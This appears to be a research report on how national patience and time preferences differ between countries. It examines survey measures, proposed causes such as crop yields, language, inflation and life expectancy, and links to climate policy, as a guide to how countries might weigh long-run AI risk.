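According to Science Focus' *Top 10*, Sweden has the highest patience score, at 1.07, followed by the Netherlands at 0.95 and the United States at 0.81. Germany is seventh at 0.62 and the United Kingdom tenth at 0.54. China, India, Japan and Brazil are outside the top ten, so none scores above 0.54. Falk and colleagues describe China, Japan and South Korea as exceptions to a general pattern of impatience in South and East Asia, which suggests all three score above the regional average of zero. India is in the more impatient part of that region, and Brazil is in a region where most populations appear impatient.

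If patience about money determines how much weight countries give to long-run AI risk, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States should be among those that give it the most, and Brazil and India should give it less.

The scores do predict some behaviour. In almost every country, more patient people were more likely to save and had more education. *Patience, Risk-Taking, and Human Capital Investment across Countries* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues) compared the scores with results from PISA, the international tests of school students. Patience and willingness to take risks together accounted for two-thirds of the variation in students' skills between countries, with patience raising skills and risk-taking lowering them. But people who save or study get the rewards themselves, whereas a citizen who supports AI regulation personally gets almost none of the benefit.

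### Differences within countries

Falk and colleagues calculated their figure of 13.5 per cent for variation between countries by comparing the variance of the country averages with the variance of all individual scores. The other 86.5 per cent is variation among people in the same country, so the standard deviation within a typical country is √0.865, or about 0.93. This is larger than the gap of 0.73 between South and East Asia and the group of the United States, Canada and Australia.

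To see how much two such populations overlap, take one person at random from each and assume that scores in both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.93. The difference between the two people is 0.73 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.93 × √2, or 1.32. The person from the more patient group is then the more patient of the two with probability

Φ(0.73 / 1.32) ≈ 0.71

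where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In other words, someone who guessed which of the two was more patient from their nationalities alone would be right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. For an American and a Briton, the figure is 58 per cent.

Part of the variation within countries is measurement error. When people answer a question of this kind twice, their answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, according to Falk and colleagues. If the correlation is 0.55, about 25 per cent of the true variation lies between countries, and the 71 per cent in the example rises to 79 per cent.

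Even so, a moderate difference in averages could matter in politics. Under the original assumptions, about 78 per cent of people in the United States, Canada and Australia are more patient than the world average, compared with 50 per cent in South and East Asia. A policy that appealed only to these more patient people would easily win a referendum in the first group of countries and tie in the second.

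Age may be one reason why leaders differ in patience from their citizens, since political leaders are usually older than the people they govern. In OECD countries, which are mostly rich, patience is highest in middle age, but elsewhere it falls steadily as people get older. Age is not a strong predictor, though, as country, age, sex and self-rated maths skill together explain only about 17 per cent of the variation in patience between individuals.

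### Longer delays and losses

Two other large surveys asked questions that the Global Preferences Survey left out. Wang, Rieger and Hens (*How time preferences differ*, 2016) surveyed students in 53 countries about delays of up to ten years. In one question, students chose between a payment now and a larger one a month later. In others, they stated how much they would need to receive in one year, or in ten, to give up a payment today.

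Answers for two different delays make it possible to separate present bias from longer-term patience. In a widely used model, one euro in t years is worth

β × δ^t

today. Here δ is the yearly discount factor, and β is an extra reduction that applies to everything that is not immediate. If β is 1, there is no present bias. A student who would give up 100 euros today for 120 in a year, or for 250 in ten years, has a δ of 0.92 and a β of 0.90.

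In all 53 countries, students discounted the near future more steeply than the distant future. Countries also differed more over short delays than over long ones. A ranking based on short delays may therefore exaggerate how much countries disagree about distant harm, which would be a problem for the hypothesis about AI.

Rieger and colleagues compared the students' answers with the Global Preferences Survey in the 40 countries that both covered. The survey's measure of national patience correlated at 0.63 with students' willingness to wait a month, 0.54 with β and only 0.38 with δ. The survey's measure therefore seems to reflect attitudes to short delays more than the long-run discount factor, which matters most for distant losses. With only 40 countries, though, some of the difference between these correlations could be due to chance.

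In a later survey of 13,629 people in 61 countries, researchers asked about losses as well as gains. Each respondent first chose between about a tenth of average monthly household income now and 10 per cent more in a year. In the United States, this meant 500 dollars now or 550 in a year. People who took the 500 dollars were then offered 600 to wait and, if they refused again, 750. People who had chosen to wait got lower offers of 510 and then 505. The researchers repeated the choices with payments that respondents would have to make, and again with gains ten times as large. They combined these answers with answers to several other questions into a score from 0 to 19, where higher numbers mean steeper discounting.

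The average score was lowest in Japan, at 7.1, and highest in Argentina, at 14.1. If the scores are normally distributed, a random Japanese respondent would be more patient than a random Argentine about 92 per cent of the time. But across all 61 countries, differences between countries explained no more than 20 per cent of the variation. This is close to the 13.5 per cent in the Global Preferences Survey, even though the questions and recruitment methods were different.

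The samples were much less representative than Gallup's. Most respondents came from online discussions, social media and the researchers' own networks, so they were younger and better educated than average for their countries. The median country had only 209 respondents. These sampling differences may partly explain why Japan came first in this survey but was not in the top ten in the Global Preferences Survey.

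The results for losses are the most relevant to AI. People in poorer countries discounted future gains more steeply than people in richer ones, but the researchers did not find this pattern for payments respondents had to make. People in countries with very high inflation strongly preferred to receive money at once, but they did not discount payments as extremely. About 40 per cent of respondents discounted gains more than losses. These results fit those of Gong and colleagues, and suggest that a country's rank on patience for receiving money is a poor guide to how its people weigh a future loss.

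### Where the measures disagree

The table compares national patience in the Global Preferences Survey with seven other measures, using correlations from Falk and colleagues and from Rieger and colleagues. The last column converts each correlation into the share of country pairs that the two measures would rank in the same order. If both measures are normally distributed and their correlation is r, that share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Unrelated measures would agree on half the pairs.

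| Measure compared with survey patience | Countries | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-oriented practices (GLOBE) | 43 | 0.68 | 74% |
| Students' willingness to wait a month | 40 | 0.63 | 72% |
| Pace of life | 23 | 0.60 | 70% |
| Hofstede's long-term orientation | 56 | 0.44 | 65% |
| Students' long-run discount factor, δ | 40 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Thrift as a quality to teach children | 60 | 0.09 | 53% |
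| Future-oriented values (GLOBE) | 43 | −0.54 | 32% |

Pace of life is the only one of these measures based on watching what people do. Researchers timed pedestrians and postal clerks and checked whether public clocks were accurate. Patient countries also tend to be fast and punctual, which is some evidence that the survey measures more than how people answer questions about money.

Hofstede's long-term orientation and survey patience rank only about two in three pairs of countries in the same order. Hofstede's measure places Asian and Eastern European countries higher and Western Europe considerably lower. Some of the difference may come from its items on friendship and national pride, and some from its respondents, who were mainly employees of the computer company IBM. Falk and colleagues found that their survey measure of patience predicts economic development much better than Hofstede's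 measure does, but that does not make it a better guide to attitudes to AI.

Respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs, could choose thrift as one of the qualities children should learn at home. Choosing thrift is almost unrelated to patience, although some researchers have treated it as a sign of long-term thinking. People who chose thrift also tended to have less education, whereas patient people tend to have more.

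The most surprising result in the table is the negative correlation at the bottom. In the GLOBE survey, respondents described how far people in their society plan for the future (practices) and how far they should (values). Patience about money tends to be higher in countries with stronger future-oriented practices but lower in those with stronger future-oriented values. This may be because people ask for more planning where they see too little of it. Someone who lives with power cuts and unfinished roads may strongly want the government to think ahead, yet still have good reason to take 100 euros today rather than wait for a larger sum.

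This matters for opinion surveys on AI, which usually ask what governments ought to do. A public that wants its government to put long-run risks first may be expressing future-oriented values. If so, that demand could well be stronger in countries that score low on patience, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

### Combining the measures

From the common factor in their ten measures, Rieger and colleagues produced a single score for 117 countries and regions. They first expressed each measure in standard deviations from its average across countries. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of variables that captures the most variation. A country's score is the weighted average of whatever measures exist for it:

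score = Σ(w × z) / Σw

Here z is the country's position on a measure and w is the weight of that measure. The weight is 0.72 for patience from the Global Preferences Survey and 0.32 for long-term orientation.

A country's score can therefore depend on which studies included it. A country 0.5 standard deviations above average on patience and 1.5 above average on long-term orientation would score 0.81 with both measures, 0.5 with only the patience data, and 1.5 with only the long-term orientation data. For this reason, Rieger and colleagues advise against using their data to rank countries, and recommend that statistical analyses give less weight to countries with little data.

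The combined score follows broadly the same pattern as the Global Preferences Survey, partly because the survey is one of its inputs. English-speaking countries and Central and Northern Europe score highest, South and East Asia have medium to high scores, and South America, Southern Europe and Africa score low. Across the 76 countries the survey covers, the two scores correlate at 0.89. The combined score correlates at −0.67 with future-oriented values in GLOBE, so countries whose people most want planning for the future generally score as impatient. This score may reasonably summarize how people behave with money and time, but it is probably a poor measure of how much they care about the future.

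In *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026) built a newer dataset covering 116 countries by combining existing surveys into synthetic scores. They found broadly similar patterns across sources, but also some systematic differences depending on how researchers measured patience. 190 Research Blog's *The Cultural Geography of Choice* reports that country rankings were very stable across surveys with representative samples, and takes this as evidence that the differences between countries are real.

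That is good evidence that national differences in patience aren't just an accident of one survey's wording. The check isn't fully independent, because the Global Preferences Survey is one of the sources and five of the six researchers had also worked on it. Stable rankings also don't show that the surveys measure the kind of patience that matters for AI.

### Self-ratings and real choices

The weights of 0.71 and 0.29 come from students at one German university, so they might not suit other countries. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) repeated the German test with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. To measure patience, they gave each student two lists of 25 choices between money today and more money in 12 months. The payments were real, and the laboratories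 guaranteed to pay a year later and adjust the amount for inflation. The students also answered more than 100 survey questions.

In every country, the hypothetical versions of the experiments best predicted what students did with real money. This supports the staircase and partly answers the worry about imaginary payments. Self-ratings also predicted the paid choices, but less well. When Kosfeld and colleagues looked for common components in the data, hypothetical and paid choices belonged to one component and self-ratings formed another.

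The two parts of the patience score therefore seem to measure different things. Two countries can have the same total even if one scores higher on the staircase and the other on the self-rating. The self-rating may be closer to future orientation in general, since it does not mention money. But people may judge themselves against their neighbours, so a fairly patient person in a very patient country might give herself a low rating.

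Neither method is clearly better. Paid choices seemed to be more closely related to differences between countries, such as development and corruption, while survey answers were more closely related to differences between individuals, such as smoking and investing. Kosfeld and colleagues could not tell which set of relationships was closer to the truth. Researchers studying AI policy would be sensible to report the staircase and the self-rating separately and check whether they lead to the same conclusion.

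### Are China and the United States "long-term" cultures?

Hofstede's score and the Global Preferences Survey rank China and the United States in opposite order. Hofstede's score places China well above the United States, consistent with commentators' frequent description of China as the country that plans further ahead. The Global Preferences Survey ranks the United States third out of 76 countries for patience and China outside the top ten.

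The two measures therefore lead to opposite predictions for the two leading AI powers. Americans should be more willing than the Chinese to give up near-term benefit to reduce long-run AI risk if the prediction is based on survey patience, and less willing if it is based on long-term orientation. A researcher who picked the measure after looking at the two countries' policies could make either outcome look like support for the hypothesis.

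The difference between the two populations is also modest. If China's patience score is between the world average of 0 and the United Kingdom's 0.54, a randomly chosen American would be more patient than a randomly chosen Chinese person 58 to 73 per cent of the time, on the same assumptions as before. This comparison covers only gains, not losses.

China's reputation for long-term thinking probably comes more from its government's plans than from its people's habits. Gallup, by contrast, asked its 2,574 Chinese respondents about their own money. Americans are patient about money by world standards, and China scores high on Hofstede's long-term orientation. Both claims are safer than calling either country a long-term culture.

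### What the surveys leave out

The Global Preferences Survey is now fourteen years old. Our World in Data's *Country-level estimates of patience* (2018) has data only for 2012, so it can't show whether a country's patience has changed since. Nobody now younger than about 29 took part, because Gallup interviewed people aged 15 and over. Averages shaped by long-standing culture may change slowly, but a financial crisis, a war or high inflation could change them faster.

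The delays are also short. The staircase covers one year, the 61-country survey covered at most two years, and only the students in 53 countries considered a delay of ten years. Short delays are less of a problem for AI than for climate change if very capable AI is only a few years away, but they are still a problem for any harm that would last for generations, because nobody asked respondents how they would value a loss that continues after their own death.

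The surveys also don't measure how people respond to a possible catastrophe. A respondent who turns down 100 euros today for 154 in a year risks very little, and both outcomes are pleasant. Preventing an AI disaster means making a definite sacrifice now to reduce the chance of an uncertain and possibly unprecedented loss. That decision depends on attitudes to risk as well as patience. Across countries, patience and willingness to take risks have a weak positive correlation of 0.23. Patience is high in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada and Australia, but willingness to take risks is below average in Western Europe (−0.11) and above average in the other three countries (0.15). These two groups might respond quite differently to the same danger from AI.

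Finally, the money in these questions always goes to the respondent. Protecting people who are not yet born is closer to altruism, which the Global Preferences Survey measured separately, with a hypothetical donation and a question about giving to good causes. Across the 76 countries, average patience and average altruism are almost uncorrelated (−0.01), so people in more patient countries are, on average, no more generous than people in less patient ones.

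## Studies of why countries differ in patience

Countries may differ in patience because parents have passed down different habits for centuries, or because people live in different conditions now. Differences rooted in old culture would probably outlast any round of AI negotiations, while differences caused by present conditions might shrink as poorer countries become richer and more stable. Evidence supports both explanations, but neither gives reason to expect a country's patience to change much in the next few years.

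### Crop yields and long-term orientation

In *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, Galor and Özak (2016) argue that people are more long-term oriented today if their ancestors lived on productive farmland. In their model, adults work for two periods and choose between two ways of living. Foraging and subsistence farming give R₀ units of food in each period. Planting crops leaves only 1 unit in the first period but gives R₁ in the second. With logarithmic utility, planting is the better choice for anyone whose discount factor between the periods is above

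ln R₀ / (ln R₁ − ln R₀)

If R₀ is 2 and R₁ is 8, the threshold is 0.5. If better land raises R₁ to 16, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 1/3, so more people plant. Planters end up richer and have more children, who inherit their patience. Good harvests also make planters more willing to wait. Over many generations, patient people become more common, especially where planting yields more.

To test this, Galor and Özak estimated how many calories the land in each part of the world could produce with simple methods and no irrigation. They used potential harvests because actual harvests might depend on farmers' patience. Across 87 countries, allowing for differences between continents, one standard deviation more potential yield was associated with a score 7.4 points higher on Hofstede's 100-point scale of long-term orientation. The difference rose to 13.3 points, about half a standard deviation,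 when they controlled for other geographical factors and used the yields of the places where each population's ancestors had lived. When they included yields for both the ancestral and the present location, only the ancestral yields were associated with long-term orientation, which suggests that migrants took the trait with them. The length of the growing season had no clear effect in most of their comparisons.

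After 1500, crops such as maize and potatoes spread between the Americas and the rest of the world, raising potential yields much more in some regions than in others. Galor and Özak treat these gains as a natural experiment, assuming they were unrelated to how patient people already were. Countries with ancestral yields one standard deviation higher before 1500 scored 10.6 points higher on long-term orientation, and a gain one standard deviation larger after 1500 was associated with another 9.9 points. The gains were also associated with long-term orientation in countries that had received few migrants, which is evidence against the possibility that patient people had moved to the best land.

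Galor and Özak also studied 2,584 people in Europe with at least one foreign-born parent. These people had said whether they generally planned for the future or took each day as it came. Among people born in the same country, a one-standard-deviation higher yield before 1500 in a parent's country of origin was associated with answers 2.3 to 5.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. The effect was largest when both parents came from abroad. Gains in yield after 1500 made no clear difference in this group.

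Galor and Özak's results are fairly good evidence that some of the variation in long-term orientation is old, but they leave most of it unexplained. In the comparison of countries, ancestral yields before 1500 added about 8 percentage points to the share of variation explained, and later gains in yields added about 5. The results also may not apply to patience about money, since Hofstede's scale ranks countries quite differently from the Global Preferences Survey.

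### Ancestral distance, religion and latitude

Becker, Enke and Falk (2020), in *Ancient Origins of the Global Variation in Economic Preferences*, looked much further back, to the spread of early humans out of Africa. They used genetic and linguistic differences to estimate how long ago populations separated, and compared this with the gap in patience for all 2,850 pairs of countries in the Global Preferences Survey. Populations that separated longer ago have had more time to go through different experiences and to drift apart genetically.

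A one-standard-deviation increase in ancestral distance was associated with a 0.11-standard-deviation wider gap in patience (standard error 0.06). This result is only marginally significant, and it accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the gaps. Among migrants from different countries who lived in the same place, the effect was 0.086 (standard error 0.03). This is stronger statistical evidence, but the groups were tiny, averaging about ten respondents per pair. Ancestral distance also cannot predict which of two populations will be more patient, and the three economists say they do not yet know the mechanism behind the link.

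Falk and colleagues also found that national patience correlates with both religion and latitude. The three most patient countries, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States, are all well north of the equator and have strong Protestant traditions. They are also rich and stable, with long life expectancy, so it is hard to tell which of these factors matters. In Galor and Özak's data, distance from the equator was not significantly associated with long-term orientation once they accounted for crop yields and other geography.

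### Language and the future tense

In 2013, the economist Keith Chen proposed that grammar affects saving. English speakers normally have to mark the future, as in "it will rain tomorrow", while German speakers can say "it rains tomorrow". Chen suggested that marking the future makes it seem more distant and therefore less important. He found that speakers of languages that mark the future weakly, like German, saved more, smoked less and retired with more wealth.

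The World's *does language you speak determine how much money you save* (2011) reported that, in an early version of Chen's research, speakers of languages that mark the future strongly were 30 per cent less likely to have saved in a given year, after controlling for education, income and religion. By retirement they had saved over 200,000 dollars less on average. The linguist John McWhorter objected that research covering so many languages is prone to mistakes, because nobody knows enough about how all of them work.

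A more serious problem is that many languages are related. German and Norwegian both mark the future weakly, but they have a common ancestor and their speakers have much else in common, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence. Suppose that 100 languages belong to five families of 20, that all languages in a family treat the future in the same way, and that saving within a family correlates at 0.5. The 100 languages then provide only as much evidence as

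100 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 9.5

unrelated ones. Roberts, Winters and Chen (2015), in *Future tense and economic decisions*, reanalysed the link to deal with this problem, which Chen's original analysis had ignored. Banerjee and Urminsky interpret the new results as evidence that shared culture explains at least part of it.

Hungarian allows a test within a single language, since its speakers can use either the present or the future tense for future events. In *Endogenous language use and patience*, Keller, Kiss and Szakál (2024) asked nearly 3,500 students, in four separate samples, to choose between 10,000 forints now and a larger sum in two weeks. The students then completed sentences about future events. Those who used the present tense were not consistently more patient. This counts against the idea that the tense people choose reflects their patience, but it does not rule out an effect of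 growing up with one language instead of another.

The earlier studies that Keller and colleagues review had mixed results. In one bilingual city, German-speaking children were more willing to wait than Italian-speaking ones, even after researchers accounted for intelligence and family background. Two surveys of bilingual people found more concern for the future when the interview was in a language whose grammar marks the future weakly. But changing the tense of the instructions in laboratory experiments had no significant effect. In *Language and economic behaviour*, Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much people used the future tense and concluded that using it makes them discount the future less, the opposite of Chen's prediction. Language is therefore a weak reason to think that national differences in patience are permanent.

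### Inflation, life expectancy and institutions

People may have good reasons to take money now. If prices rise by 50 per cent a year, 750 dollars next year will buy only what 500 dollars buys today, so even a perfectly patient person gains nothing by waiting for the larger sum. This probably explains some of the steep discounting of gains that the 61-country survey found in countries with very high inflation.

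The same survey found steeper discounting in more unequal countries and, except among the very richest, in people with fewer financial assets. But income relative to the local median made no clear difference to overall discounting. Living in a difficult economy may therefore matter more than being poor by local standards.

Life expectancy is another possible cause, since people who expect to die sooner have less time to enjoy a delayed reward. In *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience*, Sunde, Falk and Hermle (2026) combined the Global Preferences Survey with official estimates of remaining life expectancy by country, age and sex. They then compared the differences between age groups across countries. For example, the gap in remaining life expectancy between 20-year-olds and 50-year-olds is different in the United States than in South Africa. If life expectancy affects patience, the gap in patience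 should differ accordingly. This method prevents lasting differences between countries from driving the result.

People who could expect to live ten years longer were, on average, 0.16 standard deviations more patient. Life expectancy at the time of a person's birth made no additional difference, which suggests that current prospects matter more than conditions at the start of life. If the same relationship held between countries, life expectancy would explain only a small part of the 0.73 gap in patience between South and East Asia and the United States, Canada and Australia, because a gap that large would require a difference of about 45 years in life expectancy. Sunde and colleagues also caution that their evidence is correlational.

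Institutions may matter too, since waiting makes sense only if nobody is likely to take the reward away. 190 Research Blog reports that patient countries tend to have stronger democratic institutions. Sunde and colleagues found that people who think well of their country's institutions are more patient. They describe a similar link with the quality of the institutions people have lived under, but in their main estimates neither this quality nor lifetime experience of democracy has a statistically significant association with patience.

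The division of Germany after the Second World War provides a more direct test of how a political system affects patience. Economists compared former residents of the two states and found less present bias among those from the East, but could not detect a difference in longer-term patience. Four decades under a very different government and economy had apparently not changed longer-term patience much.

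### Shocks in childhood and what migrants inherit

Bad experiences in adolescence may have a lasting effect on patience. Bertermann (2026), in *The Adolescent Origins of Patience*, compared people born in different years in the same country, using data from all 76 countries in the Global Preferences Survey. Those who had lived through natural disasters, inflation crises or government defaults between the ages of 13 and 17 were less patient in later life. The same events had no detectable effect on people who were younger or older at the time.

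Research on children also suggests that shocks reduce patience. In rich countries, children usually become more patient as they grow up. Sutter (2026), in *Shocks disrupt patience growth in children and youth*, reports that patience instead fell between ages 7 and 18 in Bangladesh, and attributes the decline to adverse shocks. He also studied the aftermath of a major 2013 flood in Germany and found that shocks could flatten or reverse the usual increase there.

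Bertermann found a similar pattern among children of immigrants in Germany. Instability in their parents' country of origin made them less patient if it happened when they were teenagers, even though they experienced it only through their families. He concludes that the effect is psychological and not caused by material hardship.

His result makes other research on migrants harder to interpret. In *Cultural Determinants of Household Saving Behavior*, Fuchs-Schündeln, Masella and Paule-Paludkiewicz (2019) found that second-generation immigrants in Germany save more if their parents came from a country that values thrift or wealth, and they found the same in British data. Economists often take such results as evidence of lasting culture, because the children grew up in the same country as the people they are compared with. But parents can also pass on the effects of a recent crisis, so a difference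 that survives migration may be only one generation old.

This objection applies less to Galor and Özak's migrant test because the test uses crop yields from before 1500. Still, productive land could have made the parents' country richer or more stable during the parents' lifetimes, and they could have passed on the effects of that wealth or stability instead of an ancient habit of waiting.

### Wealth as cause and effect

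Patience can make a country rich, and wealth can make its people patient. Suppose that one extra unit of patience, P, raises log income, Y, by b units, and that one extra unit of log income raises patience by a units:

Y = bP + u

P = aY + v

Here u and v are all other influences on income and patience. If these are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between patience and income is

(a + b) / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²))

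In the Global Preferences Survey, patience accounts for 39 per cent of the variation in log income between countries, a correlation of about 0.62. Very different combinations of a and b produce that correlation. The last column of the table shows how much patience would rise if an outside event, such as the discovery of oil, increased u by one unit.

| Effect of patience on income (b) | Effect of income on patience (a) | Correlation | Rise in patience after the outside event |
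|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The correlation alone therefore cannot show whether economic growth would make an impatient country more patient. Growth would have no effect in the case described in the first row and a large effect in the case described in the last.

Among the 50 countries for which Galor and Özak had figures, those with income per head one standard deviation higher in 1870 score, on average, 10.6 points higher on long-term orientation today. This is only weak evidence that wealth made people more long-term oriented, because a culture that was already long-term oriented could also have produced the wealth. Crop yields still predicted long-term orientation after Galor and Özak accounted for income in 1870, so past wealth does not explain the agricultural result.

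Natural disasters are more useful than inflation crises and defaults for separating cause from effect. Impatience does not cause earthquakes, but impatient voters may bring about inflation or default by choosing governments that borrow too much. Bertermann compares people of different ages in the same country, which removes the effect of lasting national differences in patience but not of changes in a country's patience over time.

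Patience and prosperity most likely affect each other. Sunde and colleagues suggest that this could trap countries in poverty. Where lives are short, people have less reason to invest in education or equipment, so incomes stay low, which in turn helps keep lives short.

### How quickly patience could change

Goossens (2025) notes that research on the stability of time preferences is scarce, but the results above allow rough, indirect estimates of how fast patience changes.

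If life expectancy rose by three months every year, it would increase by two and a half years in a decade. If the relationship is causal, this would raise average patience by about 0.04 standard deviations on Sunde and colleagues' estimate, which is much smaller than the gap of 0.27 between the United States and the United Kingdom.

A crisis that affected only teenagers would also change the national average slowly. People aged 13 to 17 in 2026 will make up about 8 per cent of adults under 81 in 2031, assuming age groups of equal size. Even if a crisis lowered their patience by 0.2 standard deviations, the average among adults under 81 would fall by only 0.016 standard deviations. Most of the teenagers would not reach the usual age of national leaders before the 2050s.

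Deeply rooted culture can change too. Galor and Özak point out that immigrants' cultural traits can converge with those of their new country within a few generations, but even two generations take about fifty years. Policy might help. In ECONtribute's *World Savings Day on October 30*, the economist Thomas Dohmen argues that development policy should encourage patient behaviour. If governments did this mainly through schools, it would still take decades to reach most voters.

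Governments may have to make their main decisions about advanced AI within a few years, if forecasts of its arrival are roughly right. National patience will probably stay about the same over that period, whether its causes are ancient or recent, so an agreement that depended on first making people more patient would come too late.

People's answers to survey questions could change much faster. If a country ended very high inflation, its people might become willing, within a year or two, to wait for money, because the money would keep its value. But this would probably have little effect on their attitudes to AI risk, because inflation reduces what a future payment will buy without making a future catastrophe less harmful. The 61-country survey's results for payments fit this reasoning.

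The reason for a country's impatience matters as much as its patience score. People who take money now because of inflation may care about future disasters as much as anyone. People who expect to die sooner have less personal stake in a loss twenty years away, though they may still care for their children's sake.

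## Climate data: whether patient countries do more about climate change

Climate change is the best-studied case of countries making sacrifices now to avoid later harm to the whole world. If patience affects how governments treat long-run AI risk, it should probably affect climate policy too. Patient countries have stronger environmental policies, but they are also richer and better governed, and most of the difference disappears when researchers control for both.

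### How the studies work

Most of these studies use regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while others stay constant. With one observation per country, the equation is

policy = α + β × patience + γ × controls + error

The controls are other features of a country that could affect its policy, such as income or democracy. The coefficient β is the average difference in policy between two countries that have the same controls but differ by one unit of patience. If patience and policy are both measured in standard deviations, a β of 0.2 means that a country one standard deviation more patient has, on average, a policy score 0.2 standard deviations higher.

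Researchers have used quite different measures of climate action. Rieger and colleagues used petrol prices, which are easy to compare, but governments also tax petrol to raise revenue, and some oil producers subsidise it. Yale University's Environmental Performance Index combines 40 indicators, including air quality, waste management and biodiversity, so it covers much more than climate policy.

The Climate Laws, Institutions and Measures Index reflects government decisions more directly and runs from 0 to 1. National climate laws, emissions targets and dedicated institutions make up 40 per cent of the score, and measures in sectors such as energy and transport make up another 40 per cent. International cooperation and cross-sector measures count for 10 per cent each. In a sample of 68 countries, the United Kingdom scored highest, at 0.80, and Saudi Arabia lowest, at 0.02.

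Studies measure patience in different ways, including choices about money, Hofstede's long-term orientation and grammar. Their samples range from about 60 to just over 120 countries, which limits how many controls researchers can include before the estimates become unreliable.

### Patience before and after controls

The most favourable result for the hypothesis comes from Cai, Murtazashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Patience and climate change mitigation*. They found that patient societies were more likely to adopt policies to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, after controlling for other relevant factors. They suggest that people in these societies accept present costs more readily, cooperate more easily and support governments that plan ahead.

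Schaub reached a more sceptical conclusion two years later in *Global relationships between time preference and environmental policy performance*. He used three measures of time preference, including one he built from Google searches to cover more African and Asian countries. Long-term oriented countries had better environmental policies on all three measures, but in most cases this was because they were more economically developed or differed in other ways. After he controlled for these factors, only the Google measure still gave some positive results, and even for that measure the factors explained most of the original relationship.

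Rieger and colleagues' petrol price results show the same pattern. Their patience index had a coefficient of 0.45 when they controlled for the volatility of economic growth, 0.33 when they controlled for interest rates instead, and 0.20 when they controlled for income per head. The last estimate is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023), in *National Differences in Age and Future-Oriented Indicators Relate to Environmental Performance*, tested several measures against the Yale index, including patience in the 61-country survey of gains and losses, Hofstede's long-term orientation, and an index of intergenerational solidarity, meaning a country's willingness to sacrifice for future generations. They first controlled only for the age of the country, then also for the size of its economy and the quality of its governance.

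The table shows the coefficients before and after researchers added income or governance. The figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Measure | Outcome | Countries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined patience index (Rieger and colleagues) | Petrol price | 107–109 | 0.45 | 0.20 (−0.02 to 0.42) |
| Patience in the 61-country survey (Syropoulos and colleagues) | Yale index | up to 61 | 0.62 | 0.08 (−0.24 to 0.40) |
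| Long-term orientation (Syropoulos and colleagues) | Yale index | up to 101 | 0.42 | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.34) |
| Intergenerational solidarity (Syropoulos and colleagues) | Yale index | up to 118 | 0.49 | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.28) |

Adding the controls cuts every coefficient by more than half, and only the one for long-term orientation remains clearly above zero. Patience in the 61-country survey goes from having the largest coefficient to the smallest, but its interval is wide, so a moderate effect is still possible.

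Governance explains most of that fall. When a regression has only two explanatory variables, patience (p) and governance (g), and all variables are in standard deviations, one can calculate the coefficient on patience from the correlations alone:

β = (r_yp − r_yg × r_pg) / (1 − r_pg²)

Here y is environmental performance. Its correlation with patience is 0.602 and its correlation with governance 0.719, while patience and governance correlate at 0.705. The formula gives a β of about 0.19, so controlling for governance alone reduces the coefficient from 0.60 to 0.19. (This is approximate, because the three correlations cover different sets of countries.)

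Long-term orientation still predicts environmental performance after the controls, partly because it is less correlated with governance (0.33). But Syropoulos and colleagues controlled for total GDP rather than income per head. Total GDP is almost unrelated to environmental performance (a correlation of 0.06), because some very large economies, such as China and India, perform poorly and some small ones, such as Denmark, perform well. Controlling for governance probably removes much of the effect of income per head, but perhaps not all, so the remaining 0.19 may partly reflect wealth.

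Their study found no link between any of the three measures and greenhouse gas emissions. But it used each country's total emissions, which correlate at 0.95 with total GDP, so the differences mostly reflect the size of the economy and provide little evidence about patience either way.

The results for public opinion are hard to interpret. A survey classed more people as "concerned" about climate change in countries with higher long-term orientation (coefficient 0.44 after controls). But the coefficient for "alarmed", the survey's more worried category, was −0.20, though not clearly different from zero. Some of the additional "concerned" people in long-term oriented countries may therefore be people who would be "alarmed" elsewhere.

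Syropoulos and colleagues also found that older countries performed better on the Yale index, with a coefficient of 0.20 after controls. One theory is that people expect a country with a long past to have a long future, and so take better care of it. If so, one would expect older countries to be more patient or long-term oriented, but a country's age had no significant correlation with either, and only a weak one with solidarity between generations.

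### The future tense and climate policy

In *Talking in the present, caring for the future* (2018), Mavisakalyan, Tarverdi and Weber extended Keith Chen's theory about grammar and saving to climate policy. Countries whose main language requires speakers to mark the future scored lower on the index of climate laws and measures than countries whose main language does not. The table shows how the gap changed as the researchers added controls.

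| Controls added at each step | Difference in policy score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.146 |
| Income per head, trade and manufacturing | −0.095 |
| Population, immigration and share of people over 65 | −0.078 |
| Democracy and left-wing government | −0.081 |
| Continent | −0.061 |

The last difference is less than half the first and significant only at the 10 per cent level, but it is still fairly large in practical terms. Mavisakalyan and colleagues calculate that if Greece switched to a language without obligatory future marking, its climate policy would be as strict as Sweden's.

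Adding controls for language families, grammatical gender, geography and legal traditions increased the difference again, to −0.113. This could mean the earlier controls had hidden part of a real effect. But the final regression has nearly 30 variables and only 64 countries, so a few unusual countries could change the result considerably. The main sample has only 16 countries where most people speak a language that doesn't require future marking, and ten of those are in Europe.

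They also compared individuals, using answers from about 34,000 people in 35 countries in the 1990s. Within the same country, speakers of languages with obligatory future marking were 8.9 percentage points less likely to have bought household products they thought were better for the environment. They were also about 10 points less likely to be willing to pay higher taxes or prices to protect the environment, although this was only marginally significant. Comparing people in the same country removes national differences in income and government, but not cultural differences between language groups.

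It is unclear whether patience explains any of this. Mavisakalyan and colleagues measured long-term orientation by whether people thought children should learn thrift, and controlling for it barely changed their results. But choosing thrift is almost unrelated to patience across countries, so controlling for it could not have removed much of any effect that worked through patience.

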